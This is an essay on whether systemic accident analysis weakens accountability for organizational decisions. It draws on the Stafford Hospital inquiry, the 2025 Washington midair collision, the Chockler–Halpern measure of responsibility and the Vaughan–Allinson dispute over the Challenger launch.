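# Does systemic accident analysis weaken accountability for organizational decisions?

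## Systemic accident analysis and the meanings of accountability

Systemic accident analysis explains a disaster by how technical, human and organizational conditions interacted, rather than by a single failure or culprit. Investigators use it for air crashes, chemical releases, hospital deaths and spacecraft losses. Critics object that if everything contributed to an accident, nobody has to answer for it, and that this benefits executives and boards most. Defenders reply that older investigations looked for an error and usually stopped at front-line staff, such as nurses, pilots and plant operators. They argue that only a systemic analysis reaches the decisions executives and boards make about goals, budgets, staffing, deadlines and acceptable risk.

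The barrister Robert Francis published the final report of the public inquiry into the neglect of patients at Stafford Hospital in England on 6 February 2013. He called the search for responsible individuals a "futile exercise" because so many people were accountable, according to *Organisations not individual people are to blame, says Francis* (Kmietowicz, 2013). He thought naming individuals would feed the illusion that removing a few people was enough. The families disagreed at once. Deb Hazeldine, whose mother died in 2006 after catching a superbug at the hospital, wanted "accountability for everybody who has been failed", according to *Families call for bosses to be held responsible for deaths of relatives* (Brown, 2013). Others called for the resignation of Sir David Nicholson, the chief executive of the National Health Service (NHS), who had earlier run the regional authority that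 supervised the hospital.

Francis had told the families who had made the decisions. BBC News reported in *Stafford Hospital report* that the hospital's board chose to cut costs to win foundation trust status, which gives an NHS hospital more freedom over its own affairs, and refused to listen to patients' complaints. Francis also criticized the former chief executive, Martin Yeates, by name, as "persuasive but ineffective". Brown reported that Yeates had received a £400,000 pay-off and a £1 million pension pot. Francis's report therefore contained both the systemic finding and the leadership decision, but the families saw no consequences follow.

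In a similar, more recent case, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Washington, D.C., on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people. A year later, in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, attributed the collision to "systemic failures" in the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Army. One board member said that no individual's error had caused it. Kristen Miller-Zahn, whose brother died, blamed "the negligence of not fixing things that needed to be fixed", the Associated Press reported in *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings* (2026). The NTSB's statement of probable cause first lists the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach, then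 its failure to review the route or act on recommendations. It identifies decisions and the agency that made them, but not an individual official.

### From operator error to systemic analysis

Accident investigators traditionally traced a chain of events backward from the loss and identified one or more of them, often an operator's action, as the critical cause. Four researchers did much to change this practice, and each gave leadership decisions a different place in the explanation of accidents.

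The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, summarize it by two properties. In a system with interactive complexity, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part rapidly alters the others. Where a system has both, small independent failures combine and spread before anyone can respond, and Perrow held that some such accidents are inevitable. He still left people accountable for the decision to build, because he concluded that nobody should build such a system if its accidents would be catastrophic. Dulac and colleagues argue that he is too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy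 (adding backups), whereas designers can also remove hazards, simplify the system, or loosen the coupling. If they are right, leaders are accountable for more than Perrow allowed, since a safer design was often available and someone compromised it for another goal.

James Reason, a British psychologist, distinguished active failures from latent conditions. An active failure is a slip or violation by someone at the front line, and its effect is immediate. A latent condition, such as understaffing or a badly designed alarm, may lie dormant for years. Reason pictured an organization's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with accidents happening when the holes line up. He traced latent conditions to the decisions of designers, procedure writers and senior managers, but added that such a decision need not have been a mistake. Tracing an accident to a manager's decision therefore leaves open whether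 the decision was a bad one.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen saw the problem as one of how work shifts over time. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, Rasmussen (1997) proposed studying what shapes behaviour and where the boundaries of acceptable performance lie, instead of counting errors. Managers press for lower cost and workers look for less effort. Both pressures push the work toward the boundary, usually without an accident to show how close it is. His system runs from legislators and regulators through company managers to the work itself. Rasmussen also argued that "human error" depends largely on the standard used to judge conduct. People never follow rules to the letter, so an investigator who compares their conduct with the written procedure will always find a deviation.

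Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. In her view, an accident occurs when the controls at some level, from a valve to a regulator, fail to keep behaviour within safe limits, and the investigator asks why each control was ineffective. Her account of the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which the essay *System safety* quotes at length, lists gauges out of service, faulty alarms, too few oxygen masks and cost cutting that impaired maintenance and staffing. She judges the maintenance worker a "minor and somewhat irrelevant player" by comparison. But she also writes that the safety margin eroded through a series of decisions, "without any particular single decision to do so". Her account turns attention from a worker to a budget, as defenders of systemic analysis promise, but it also means that every manager in the series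 can reply that their own decision did not cause the accident.

Investigators in this tradition start from local rationality, the principle that people's actions made sense to them given what they knew and wanted at the time. The Associated Press reported that, according to an NTSB investigator, the controller in the Washington collision felt a "little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes beforehand, then judged the traffic manageable when one or two helicopters left. About 90 seconds before the collision, the controller's load rose to twelve aircraft. The helicopter's pilots probably had an instrument that showed them 100 feet lower than they were, and probably mistook the jet for another plane, according to Michigan Public's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington D.C* (2026). Investigators who learn these details know what to repair. But the principle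 also covers executives, and an official who put off a request to reduce traffic presumably had reasons that made sense at the time. Local rationality therefore cannot by itself separate the culpable from the innocent, because it applies equally to both.

Investigators must also guard against hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable than it was, because they always know how the events ended. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known nineteenth-century war and told different groups different endings. Each group rated the ending it had heard as more likely than did readers who had heard none. Warnings written before the event offer some protection against this bias, and the Washington record contains many. The FAA held reports of more than 80 serious close calls between helicopters and passenger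 aircraft, according to NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy in Michigan Public. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an FAA official did not act on a May 2023 request from controllers to cut the number of arrivals. These warnings still call for some caution, because a large agency receives many and the ones that mattered stand out only afterwards. But an organization that never analyzed its own data cannot easily claim that the important warnings were too hard to pick out from the rest.

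### Responsibility, accountability and blame

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "responsible", which has at least four senses. Causal responsibility means only that something contributed to the outcome. The controller who gave no safety alert contributed, and the loss of the word "circling", which the helicopter crew probably never heard over the radio, may have contributed too. Role responsibility means the duties that come with a post. The FAA was supposed to evaluate its helicopter routes every year, and Homendy said it had produced no evidence of doing so recently. A person can neglect the duties of a role without causing harm, or cause harm despite fulfilling them.

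In *What is the role of individual accountability in patient safety?*, Aveling, Parker and Dixon-Woods (2015) propose that a person can fairly be held morally responsible for a failure only if she knew the standard, had the duty to meet it, and had enough freedom and resources to do so. These conditions often protect front-line staff. They protect executives less, because executives usually have more freedom and control the resources, though an executive may not know something that subordinates withheld.

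Legal responsibility depends on how statutes and courts treat conduct, and it can differ from moral responsibility. In *The systems approach to medicine*, Dekker and Leveson describe a New Zealand surgeon whom prosecutors charged over the deaths of several patients. He had been operating with medical students as assistants because no competent help was available, yet the people whose job was to staff the operating theatre received little attention. A systemic analysis identifies more causes and often shows which roles went unfilled, but it takes a further argument to establish whether anyone involved is morally or legally at fault.

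Accountability, by contrast, is a relation between people. The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens gives the most useful definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. An actor must be obliged to explain and justify conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional tribunal or, less formally, a newspaper. Publishing information is not enough, because nobody in particular has to examine it. Consequences need not follow in every case, but they must be possible, since otherwise the actor is only providing information. Bovens also counts informal consequences, even the discomfort of explaining oneself in front of television cameras.

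This definition helps identify what is missing in a given case. In May 2026, FAA head Bryan Bedford conceded to senators that the airspace around the airport had "a bad design" and that the agency had data to prove it, according to FOX 5 DC's *FAA official acknowledges warning signs before deadly DCA crash*. The hearing had an actor, a forum, an explanation and hard questioning. But Bedford had taken the post in July 2025, six months after the collision, so he gave an account on behalf of the office, and the people who had held it when the warnings came in did not have to. At Stafford, the gap was that Francis could question and judge, and did judge, but only others could dismiss anyone.

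A forum may ask about the past or the future. Backward-looking accountability means judging who did wrong and what they deserve for it, while forward-looking accountability means deciding who must repair the harm and prevent it from happening again. Miller-Zahn's charge of negligence is an example of the first, and the NTSB's 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA and eight to the Army, are examples of the second. Defenders of systemic analysis often say that they favour forward-looking accountability, but by Bovens's standard it needs a forum and possible consequences just as much as the backward-looking kind does. Many of the NTSB's recommendations depend on what Congress, the Army and the administration choose to do. A recommendation is only advice unless a named person must report on the work to a body that can act if it is not done.

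Blame differs from both. To blame someone is to find fault and hold it against them, which anyone can do from a distance without hearing an explanation. A forum has to listen, and it may end by approving what the actor did. Dekker and Leveson call blame "the enemy of safety", arguing that people who expect punishment hide their errors, so nobody learns from them. They do not reject accountability, and they endorse a "just culture", which excuses honest error and sanctions reckless conduct. *Learning and Accountability* (2005), a law review article on patient safety, notes that some forms of accountability also make people defensive, or lead them to prefer whatever option is easiest to justify. Whether accountability has these effects depends a good deal on how the forum asks its questions.

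### Three claims about dilution

The charge that systemic analysis dilutes accountability combines three claims, and a person could accept any one of them while rejecting the others.

One objection is that systemic explanations excuse people. Once an analyst has shown how conditions led someone to act, the act no longer seems to be that person's own. The physician and ethicist Edmund Pellegrino raised this objection in medicine. According to Dekker (2010), he held that talk of "systems problems" undermines clinicians' personal control over, and accountability for, what happens to the patient. Dekker and Leveson reply that this misreads the systems approach, because every part of a system keeps its own responsibilities. The surgeon is still responsible for operating safely, and others for providing the staff and equipment. Their reply seems logically right, but the objection is also about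 psychology, and readers of a report may excuse people its authors did not mean to excuse.

A separate claim is that systemic explanations spread responsibility too thinly to act on. This can happen without anyone being excused, if very many people contributed and each one's share looks too small to justify a penalty. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands. Francis, an investigator, was making the same claim when he wrote of a "futile exercise", but some evidence suggests that he gave up too soon. Aveling and colleagues, who spent more than 660 hours observing five hospitals in England and Africa, found that the person closest to a bad outcome was only rarely the sole one responsible, but that this person's contribution was rarely negligible either. Their finding concerns mostly clinical work. It is harder to say whether individual shares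 can be identified as clearly in a boardroom, where the harm may come years after a decision.

The remaining claim is that institutions use systemic explanations to avoid consequences. A board could do this even with an accurate analysis that excused nobody and assigned every share of responsibility correctly. The whistleblowing campaigner Roger Kline made this accusation over Stafford, writing that there had been apologies and talk of learning lessons but "no heads have rolled". HSJ's *Francis: NHS chief, health secretary and ward staff are unaccountable* reports that Francis himself later told members of parliament his report had exposed a lack of accountability in the NHS from the ward up to the secretary of state.

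To prove this claim, one would have to show that leaders escape consequences they would have faced without the systemic explanation. Executives had ways of avoiding judgment long before anyone blamed the system, and blaming individuals does not have an obviously better record of holding them accountable. After the bitter controversy over Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a British paediatrician convicted over the death of a child in her care, Donaldson, Lemer and Titcombe, in *In harm's way*, observed that demands for accountability often target individual providers and rarely threaten the health systems that "manufacture risk".

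## How responsibility is divided among many contributors

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the problem of many hands in government, where many officials contribute in different ways to the same decision. The two usual responses are hierarchical responsibility, which places the whole burden on the person at the top, and collective responsibility, which places it on the organization or on all its members alike. Thompson rejected both because he thought they distort the idea of responsibility, and he preferred to ask what each official had done.

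The usual ways of assigning responsibility also have practical weaknesses. Thompson (2014) observed in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that when a political leader publicly "takes responsibility", the leader typically suffers few consequences and the search for anyone else responsible often stops. Holding only the organization responsible treats its members as equally guilty or equally innocent, whatever each of them did.

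### Thompson's two criteria

In Thompson's account, a person is responsible for an outcome to the extent that their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Aveling and colleagues used these criteria in their hospital study and treat them as necessary but not sufficient. Who counts as responsible depends largely on how strictly one reads the criteria, and *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) gives the fullest guidance on this.

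He points out that someone can be a cause of a disaster without being its main cause or being responsible for all of it. An oil company executive may have contributed less to a blowout than the crew on the rig, but if the executive neglected a duty, an investigator can fairly cite that failure as one of the most important causes. Whether an individual can be identified as a cause also depends on how the outcome is described. Perhaps no individual caused the environmental damage from the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, but an investigator is more likely to find someone who omitted the usual precautions in drilling the well.

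Ignorance excuses someone only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent, so an executive who arranges not to hear bad news cannot use the excuse that nobody reported it. Thompson holds executives responsible even for a particular mistake they did not foresee, if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because the crew had strong incentives to finish quickly. This is a moral standard, and criminal courts can require more, as the failed prosecution of P&O over the 1987 Zeebrugge ferry disaster showed.

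Officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they did not choose which options they had. Thompson responds by asking which options were realistically open to them. Perhaps the US government had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but its regulators could still have required the companies to spend more on safety. Similarly, a chief executive with a tight budget still decides how to divide it.

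### Does "many contributed" imply "nobody is responsible"?

People who draw this inference tend to think of responsibility as a fixed amount, so that each person's share shrinks as the number of contributors grows.

The idea that each additional culprit reduces the others' responsibility fails in simple cases. Suppose a manager approves a pressure vessel that she knows is cracked, and it explodes. Investigators then discover that an inspector took a bribe to pass the same vessel. They have learned nothing new about what the manager knew, what she did or what she could have done instead, so it is hard to see why the discovery should make her less responsible.

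Dividing responsibility like a cake probably seems natural because compensation is divided that way. A loss has a fixed size, so the more one defendant pays, the less the others owe. According to *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), a US judge allocated 67% of the blame for the Gulf spill to BP, which made the final decisions about the well, and the rest to its contractors. Because the percentages must add up to 100, a smaller share for BP would have meant a larger share for the contractors. But it would be odd to conclude that the contractors' engineers would have behaved worse if BP had behaved better.

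A related excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." In a large organization this is often true, since one employee can usually replace another. Thompson answers that if the excuse works for one person, it also works for each possible replacement, and then nobody is responsible for something that somebody plainly did. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, similarly call it "too quick" to conclude that joint action leaves a shortfall in individual responsibility. These arguments mean that investigators have to look at each contributor before saying that nobody is responsible, though they may not always find someone who is.

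### A formal measure of responsibility

Two computer scientists, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a way to put numbers on this. Their degree of responsibility for a cause is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this one agent. Anyone who was not a cause scores 0.

Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If the vote is 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result. Five others would first have to switch sides, making the vote 6–5. The number of other votes that must change first, k, is therefore 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), or 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, any of the six in the majority could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each of them scores 1, while the other five voters score 0. The scores add up to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second,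 so they are not shares of a fixed total.

At an imaginary chemical plant, the board defers maintenance, a manager cuts the night shift, an engineer silences an alarm, a contractor fits the wrong valve and an operator misreads a gauge. Toxic gas escapes. Undoing any one of these five failures would have prevented the release, so k is 0 for everyone, each contributor scores 1, and the operator's full score does not reduce the board's.

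Each contributor's score falls if some of the failures were redundant. If any three of the five would have been enough to cause the release, two others would have to be undone before it depended on the operator, so k is 2 and each contributor scores 1/3. If any single failure would have been enough, k is 4 and each scores 1/5. On this measure, responsibility is diluted among redundant causes but not among jointly necessary ones, however many there are.

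In James Reason's Swiss cheese model, an accident requires every hole, so everyone who made one scores 1 on this measure. Long-running neglect may be different. Patients at Stafford might well have suffered even if the hospital had had more nurses but the same managers, or better managers but the same regulators. To the extent that these causes were redundant, contributors would have low scores, which gives some support to Robert Francis's pessimism about finding responsible individuals, though the scores would still be above zero.

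The measure can also give a higher score to a decision at the top than to the acts that carried it out. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, discuss a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot a barrister who had aimed a shotgun at them. Each wound could have killed him by itself, so each marksman scores 1/3. In the paper's simplified model, none of them would have fired without an order to be ready to shoot, so the order scores 1. A leadership decision on which many subordinates' actions depend would also score 1 for the same reason. A high score is not a finding of guilt, and the inquest ruled that the police had fired lawfully.

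The measure gives stranger results for board votes. If five directors vote 3–2 to defer maintenance, and the deferral was necessary for the accident, each of the three in the majority scores 1. If the vote is 5–0, each director scores only 1/3. A director could thus lower her own score by persuading two reluctant colleagues to join her, which surely makes her conduct worse. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they measure. They also note that American tort law often does not reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility when another also caused the injury. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the whole sum from any wrongdoer who can pay.

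### Blame and what the executive believed

The degree of responsibility is calculated as if all the facts were known. Because people act without knowing all the facts, Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame. This is the average of the degrees of responsibility the agent would bear in each situation the agent considered possible before acting, weighted by how probable the agent thought each situation was.

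They illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, though none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But if each thinks he is as likely as the others to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

The important change in an executive's beliefs often comes with a warning. For example, an executive deciding whether to delay replacing a worn valve might think that one of three things is true of the plant, then revise the probabilities after reading an engineer's memo.

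| What may be true of the plant | Her responsibility for a release, if so | Probability before the memo | Probability after the memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backup valve works, so no release will follow | 0 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| The backup valve is faulty, so putting off the work will cause a release | 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| The backup valve is faulty and a corroded pipe is about to burst, and either fault is enough for a release | 1/2 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

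If she puts off the work on the valve before the memo arrives, her degree of blame is 0.02 × 1 + 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.03. If she puts it off after reading the memo, her degree of blame is 0.50 × 1 + 0.20 × 1/2 = 0.60, which is twenty times as high. Her degree of responsibility is the same in both cases because it depends only on the real condition of the plant.

If she left the memo unread, her actual beliefs still give 0.03, so the formula seems to reward executives who avoid information. To address this, Chockler and Halpern let the calculation use the beliefs she should have had, which would return the figure to 0.60. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known, because the medical literature documents the danger. The formula cannot be used to determine whether the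 lawyer is right. That requires a standard for negligent ignorance, such as Thompson's, and most of the dispute in a real case is likely to be about that standard.

One could also use the agent's beliefs after the accident. These usually give a higher figure, because the dangerous possibilities look much more probable once the gas has escaped. Hindsight bias leads people to use these later beliefs while thinking they are using the earlier ones.

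### What the measure leaves out

Before calculating a score, someone has to choose a causal model, which lists the factors that count and how they affect each other. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that there may be no right model. A model of a man's lung cancer that has no variable for smoking cannot identify smoking as a cause. Halpern regards this dependence on the model as an advantage because it shifts the argument to which model better represents the world.

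Accident investigators also choose what to include in the model. If they include only what happened in the control room, the model leaves out the budget and the board's responsibility score is 0. A systemic analysis includes the budget. If the board's decision and the operator's error were both necessary for the accident, the board's score rises to 1 and the operator's stays at 1. In such a case, the systemic analysis finds more people responsible without reducing anyone's responsibility.

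The measure also doesn't account for duty. Suppose a plant's safety director and a visitor on a tour both walk past a leaking pipe, and a report from either would have prevented a fire. The fire needed both omissions, so each scores 1. Yet watching for leaks was the director's job, and the visitor may not have recognized one. Such duties fall under role responsibility, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sets conditions for assigning them fairly. They should be clear, achievable and free of conflict, so that nobody gives an engineer a deadline too short to make the product safe. An executive who sets such a deadline is at fault for doing so, even if the engineer then makes the fatal mistake.

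The formula also leaves out authority. If the Gulf blowout needed both BP's decisions and its contractors' work, the formula gives each company a responsibility of 1, whereas the judge gave BP about two-thirds of the blame. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* interprets that ruling as placing blame first on those who made the decisions and only then on those who carried them out. People also seem to consider a person's position before the event when they judge responsibility. Lagnado and colleagues found that a model fitted people's judgments when it combined whether an agent made a difference with how important the agent had seemed for the outcome beforehand.

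Chockler and Halpern do not claim to capture moral responsibility. Their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and the available alternatives, both of which matter when an executive says that every other option was worse. The measure is best used more narrowly, to test the claim that a large number of contributors must by itself make each one's responsibility small.

### Faults that no single person or organization can fix

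Thompson thinks that identifying everyone at fault still leaves something unaccounted for, because the damage from a financial crisis or an oil spill is far greater than the individual faults added together. He is right about the mismatch, but it can also occur when only one person is at fault. A driver who glances at a phone can kill a whole family. Organizations differ in that the fault may lie in a structure built over many years by many people, some of whom have since left.

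Thompson proposes "prospective design responsibility" for structural defects. Investigators separate these defects from individual errors, then name particular people to monitor and change the structure. If those people neglect the work, everyone knows whom to hold accountable next time. The people named need to be independent of the organization and to know it well, but Thompson admits that these requirements conflict, because much of the necessary knowledge comes from friendly insiders.

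The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 decided not to blame individuals, and one of its co-chairs later said that a list of culprits would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson objects mainly because this makes prevention harder. The commission's report says that information "was not shared" without identifying who failed to share it, so a reader cannot tell which office to redesign. The commission on the Gulf spill also avoided blaming individuals, but it listed identifiable mistakes by each company. For instance, Transocean, which operated the rig, skipped a certification that might have caught flaws in the equipment. Both commissions looked for systemic causes, but only the Gulf commission left a usable record of who had done what. This suggests that accountability was lost because of how the report on the attacks was written, and that systemic analysis did not require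 the loss.

Some faults in health care extend beyond any one organization. A hospital buys equipment from many manufacturers that do not coordinate their designs, and it cannot control what they produce. Putting more pressure on each hospital separately can make such problems worse. For example, a hospital might reduce its own errors by putting red labels on syringes of muscle relaxant, but a doctor who is used to those labels may pick up the wrong syringe after moving to a hospital that uses another colour. Each hospital could show an improvement while the health service as a whole became more dangerous. How often this happens is unclear, but the mechanism is plausible. A regulator who pursues only single hospitals can therefore blame them for faults in the wider system, just as a hospital can blame a nurse for a badly designed ward.

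Airlines deal with many shared safety problems as an industry, through common standards and specialist teams that study accidents across all carriers. Hospitals mostly investigate alone, often using staff with little training in it. Coordination would help, but a parliament cannot question a whole sector. Unless a particular body has the duty and the power to set a standard for, say, syringe labels, the problem of divided responsibility will recur across the sector.

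Responsibility for software is similarly divided, and some of the excuses are particular to computing. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing: many hands, treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer as if it were a moral agent, and owning software without accepting liability for it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) have since re-examined these barriers for machine learning. Thompson's criteria deal with the excuse about bugs fairly easily. A company that says bugs are inevitable has admitted that it expected some, so it has to explain what it did to find them and limit the harm. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, make a similar point about safety-critical systems, where reducing bugs is standard practice and developers should be able to produce evidence that they did it.

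Machine learning adds more contributors. Ryan and colleagues list training data from several organizations, open-source tools, cloud services and models that may keep changing after release. They warn that the human operator can become a "liability sink" who takes the blame for outputs that result from other people's work. They propose recording during development who is assigned each safety task and what resources it needs, so that investigators can trace a failure beyond the operator.

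## Explanation and excuse in the disputes over Challenger and the 2008 financial crisis

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised NASA not to launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying why NASA launched anyway and concluded that the people involved had made a mistake but had not committed misconduct. The philosopher Robert Allinson thought her conclusion excused people who had made bad choices. Scholars of the 2008 financial crisis later had much the same argument about bankers.

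### The decision to launch

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them against hot gas. In a 1977 pressure test, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), the joint opened slightly when it should have closed. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected to the design. In January 1979 they called Thiokol's defence of it "completely unacceptable", and the Commission found no reply to their memo. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned into an O-ring. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected any such damage, and they responded to it and to later damage by raising the amount they considered acceptable.

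In July 1985, after one of the main seals had failed on a flight, NASA placed the boosters under a launch constraint, a formal status for problems serious enough to justify holding a flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol recommended not launching until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous shuttle flight. On that flight, a year earlier, more soot had leaked past an O-ring than on any other. But gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, and the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify his concern. Mulloy disputed the reasoning. His colleague George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch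 against Thiokol's advice.

Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. By Boisjoly's account, he and a colleague kept arguing against the launch and no engineer spoke in favour of it. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided to recommend launching, and Thiokol returned to the call with that recommendation. Later that night Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, but did not mention the argument. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer", and that the officials who approved the launch did not know the engineers still objected.

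### Vaughan's case for a mistake

Vaughan (2004) recalls in *Theorizing disaster* that she began by looking for a case of misconduct in which an organization's members broke rules under competitive pressure, and the Commission's report seemed to provide one. In the thirteenth month of the project, she checked the three most controversial violations against NASA's own procedures and found that the managers had followed the rules each time. Members of the Commission had thought that "waiving" a launch constraint meant ignoring it, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document recording an exception after an extra review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished the physicist and Commission member Richard Feynman, was standard wording for the danger that remained after engineers had done the required safety work, and it also appeared in the paperwork for other parts of the shuttle.

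If nobody had broken the rules, she needed another explanation for years of flights with damaged O-rings. Part of her answer was what she called the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. When a flight came back with damage, engineers first treated it as a sign of danger, then analysed it, usually found a local cause, and declared the risk acceptable. After another successful flight, that decision became a precedent for accepting a little more. Most flights came back with no damage, so a trend was hard to see. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves prepared the earlier assessments.

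This went on for years because of what Vaughan calls a culture of production, in which both managers and engineers saw trade-offs between safety, cost and schedule as ordinary engineering. NASA had won approval for the shuttle by promising Congress frequent flights that would largely pay for themselves. One booster manager told her he had spent far more time on the parachutes than on the joints. If the parachutes failed, the reusable boosters sank, which was expensive, whereas damaged O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences".

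Structural secrecy kept outsiders from intervening. Vaughan uses the term for the way an organization's size and division of labour hide problems without anyone deliberately concealing them. Each flight review began with engineers arguing all day over thick packs of charts, but the top officials saw two pages and heard ten minutes of discussion. On the night of the teleconference, the participants were in Utah, Alabama and Florida with no video link. While Thiokol had its line on mute, nobody at the other sites could hear that its engineers still objected, and those engineers did not know that people elsewhere expected the launch to be called off.

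In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan adds that all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the teleconference expecting more damage but no catastrophe. Her archival work makes it hard to believe the popular story that NASA's managers knowingly gambled with seven lives. But her conclusion depends on defining misconduct narrowly, as breaking a rule or knowingly doing wrong, and a person can be negligent without doing either. Calling the launch a mistake therefore doesn't settle how careless it was, which is what most of Allinson's objections concern.

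### Which of Allinson's objections hold

Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, reviewed Vaughan's 1996 book on the launch and accused her of portraying decision-makers as cogs whose culture had settled their choices in advance. But in the statement he quotes, she wrote only that a different decision was "unlikely" given that culture, and people can freely make choices that others could have predicted. Even "unlikely" seems too strong, because Thiokol's engineers worked in the same culture as the managers and had accepted the same damage on earlier flights, yet they advised against launching. The managers could easily have stopped the launch by repeating their first answer, since Hardy had already said that he would not overrule Thiokol. Doing so might have annoyed an important customer, but that risk did not compel them to change their answer.

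Allinson has a strong case about the burden of proof. Contractors normally had to show that their equipment was ready to fly, but that evening the burden was reversed. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", Lund told the Commission. Nobody could prove that, because cold O-rings might well have held. Allinson argues that people who propose to risk lives must show that doing so is safe. Vaughan's book attributes the reversal to Thiokol's change of position, since the company usually supported launching and this time opposed it. That may be why the reversal felt natural to the people on the call, but it does not make it reasonable. Lund said of the change, "I should have detected that, but I did not", and he could accept all of Vaughan's explanation and still believe he should have detected it.

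The reasoning behind the earlier flights was also weaker than "acceptable risk" suggests. NASA and Thiokol took comfort from tests in which an O-ring sealed even after losing about three times as much material as on any flight. Allinson repeats Feynman's reply, which compares the O-ring to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge does not have a safety factor of three, because its designers never meant the beam to crack. Vaughan is right that the engineers followed the procedure for accepting risks, but inferring a safety margin from these tests was still a mistake.

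Vaughan and Allinson agree that no rule obliged Mulloy and Reinartz to report the teleconference to their superiors. Allinson argues that this does not excuse them, because people sometimes have to do more than the rules require. The testimony supports him. Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, had advised telling Aldrich, and Reinartz confirmed to the Commission that it was his decision not to. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched had he known of the 53-degree limit. That was easy to say afterwards, but Reinartz's silence denied Thomas the chance to make that decision. According to Allinson, nobody had told the crew about the O-ring problem either.

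His claim that NASA chose the riskiest of four booster designs is only partly right. The Commission reports that NASA's evaluators did rate Thiokol last of four bidders on design, development and verification, and that officials chose it mainly because it was cheapest. But those officials considered the technical criticisms "readily correctable" and praised the joint's double O-rings as an improvement in reliability, so they did not knowingly buy a dangerous joint.

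NASA's conduct after the 1977 test is harder to defend. Vaughan points out that Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, wrote in his memo that year that making "no change" would be unacceptable, not that the design itself was. He listed possible fixes and later helped carry out some of them. However, Ray also drafted the blunter 1979 memo, so her correction does not explain away the early dissent.

Allinson takes his evidence on testing and safety staff from Vaughan's own book. She wrote that top officials "purposefully weakened" NASA's internal safety system, cut the budget for safety personnel and reduced testing requirements. He thinks this contradicts her claim that the launch decision was a mistake. It does not quite, because the officials who made those cuts did not take part in the telephone argument over the launch in January 1986. But his objection succeeds against anyone who also calls the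 cuts a mistake, because they were deliberate choices. In 1984, NASA's own safety advisory panel warned top administrators that the shuttle was not ready for routine operation.

Allinson's most speculative claim is that a parachute for the crew cabin would have saved everyone. His reason is that the cabin separated from the shuttle largely intact and fell for nearly three minutes before hitting the ocean. Vaughan maintained in her book that no system could have rescued a crew while the boosters were firing. The cabin's survival in one accident does not show that engineers could have built a reliable escape system. But if Vaughan was right, NASA had more reason to be strict about the boosters and not to put a schoolteacher on board.

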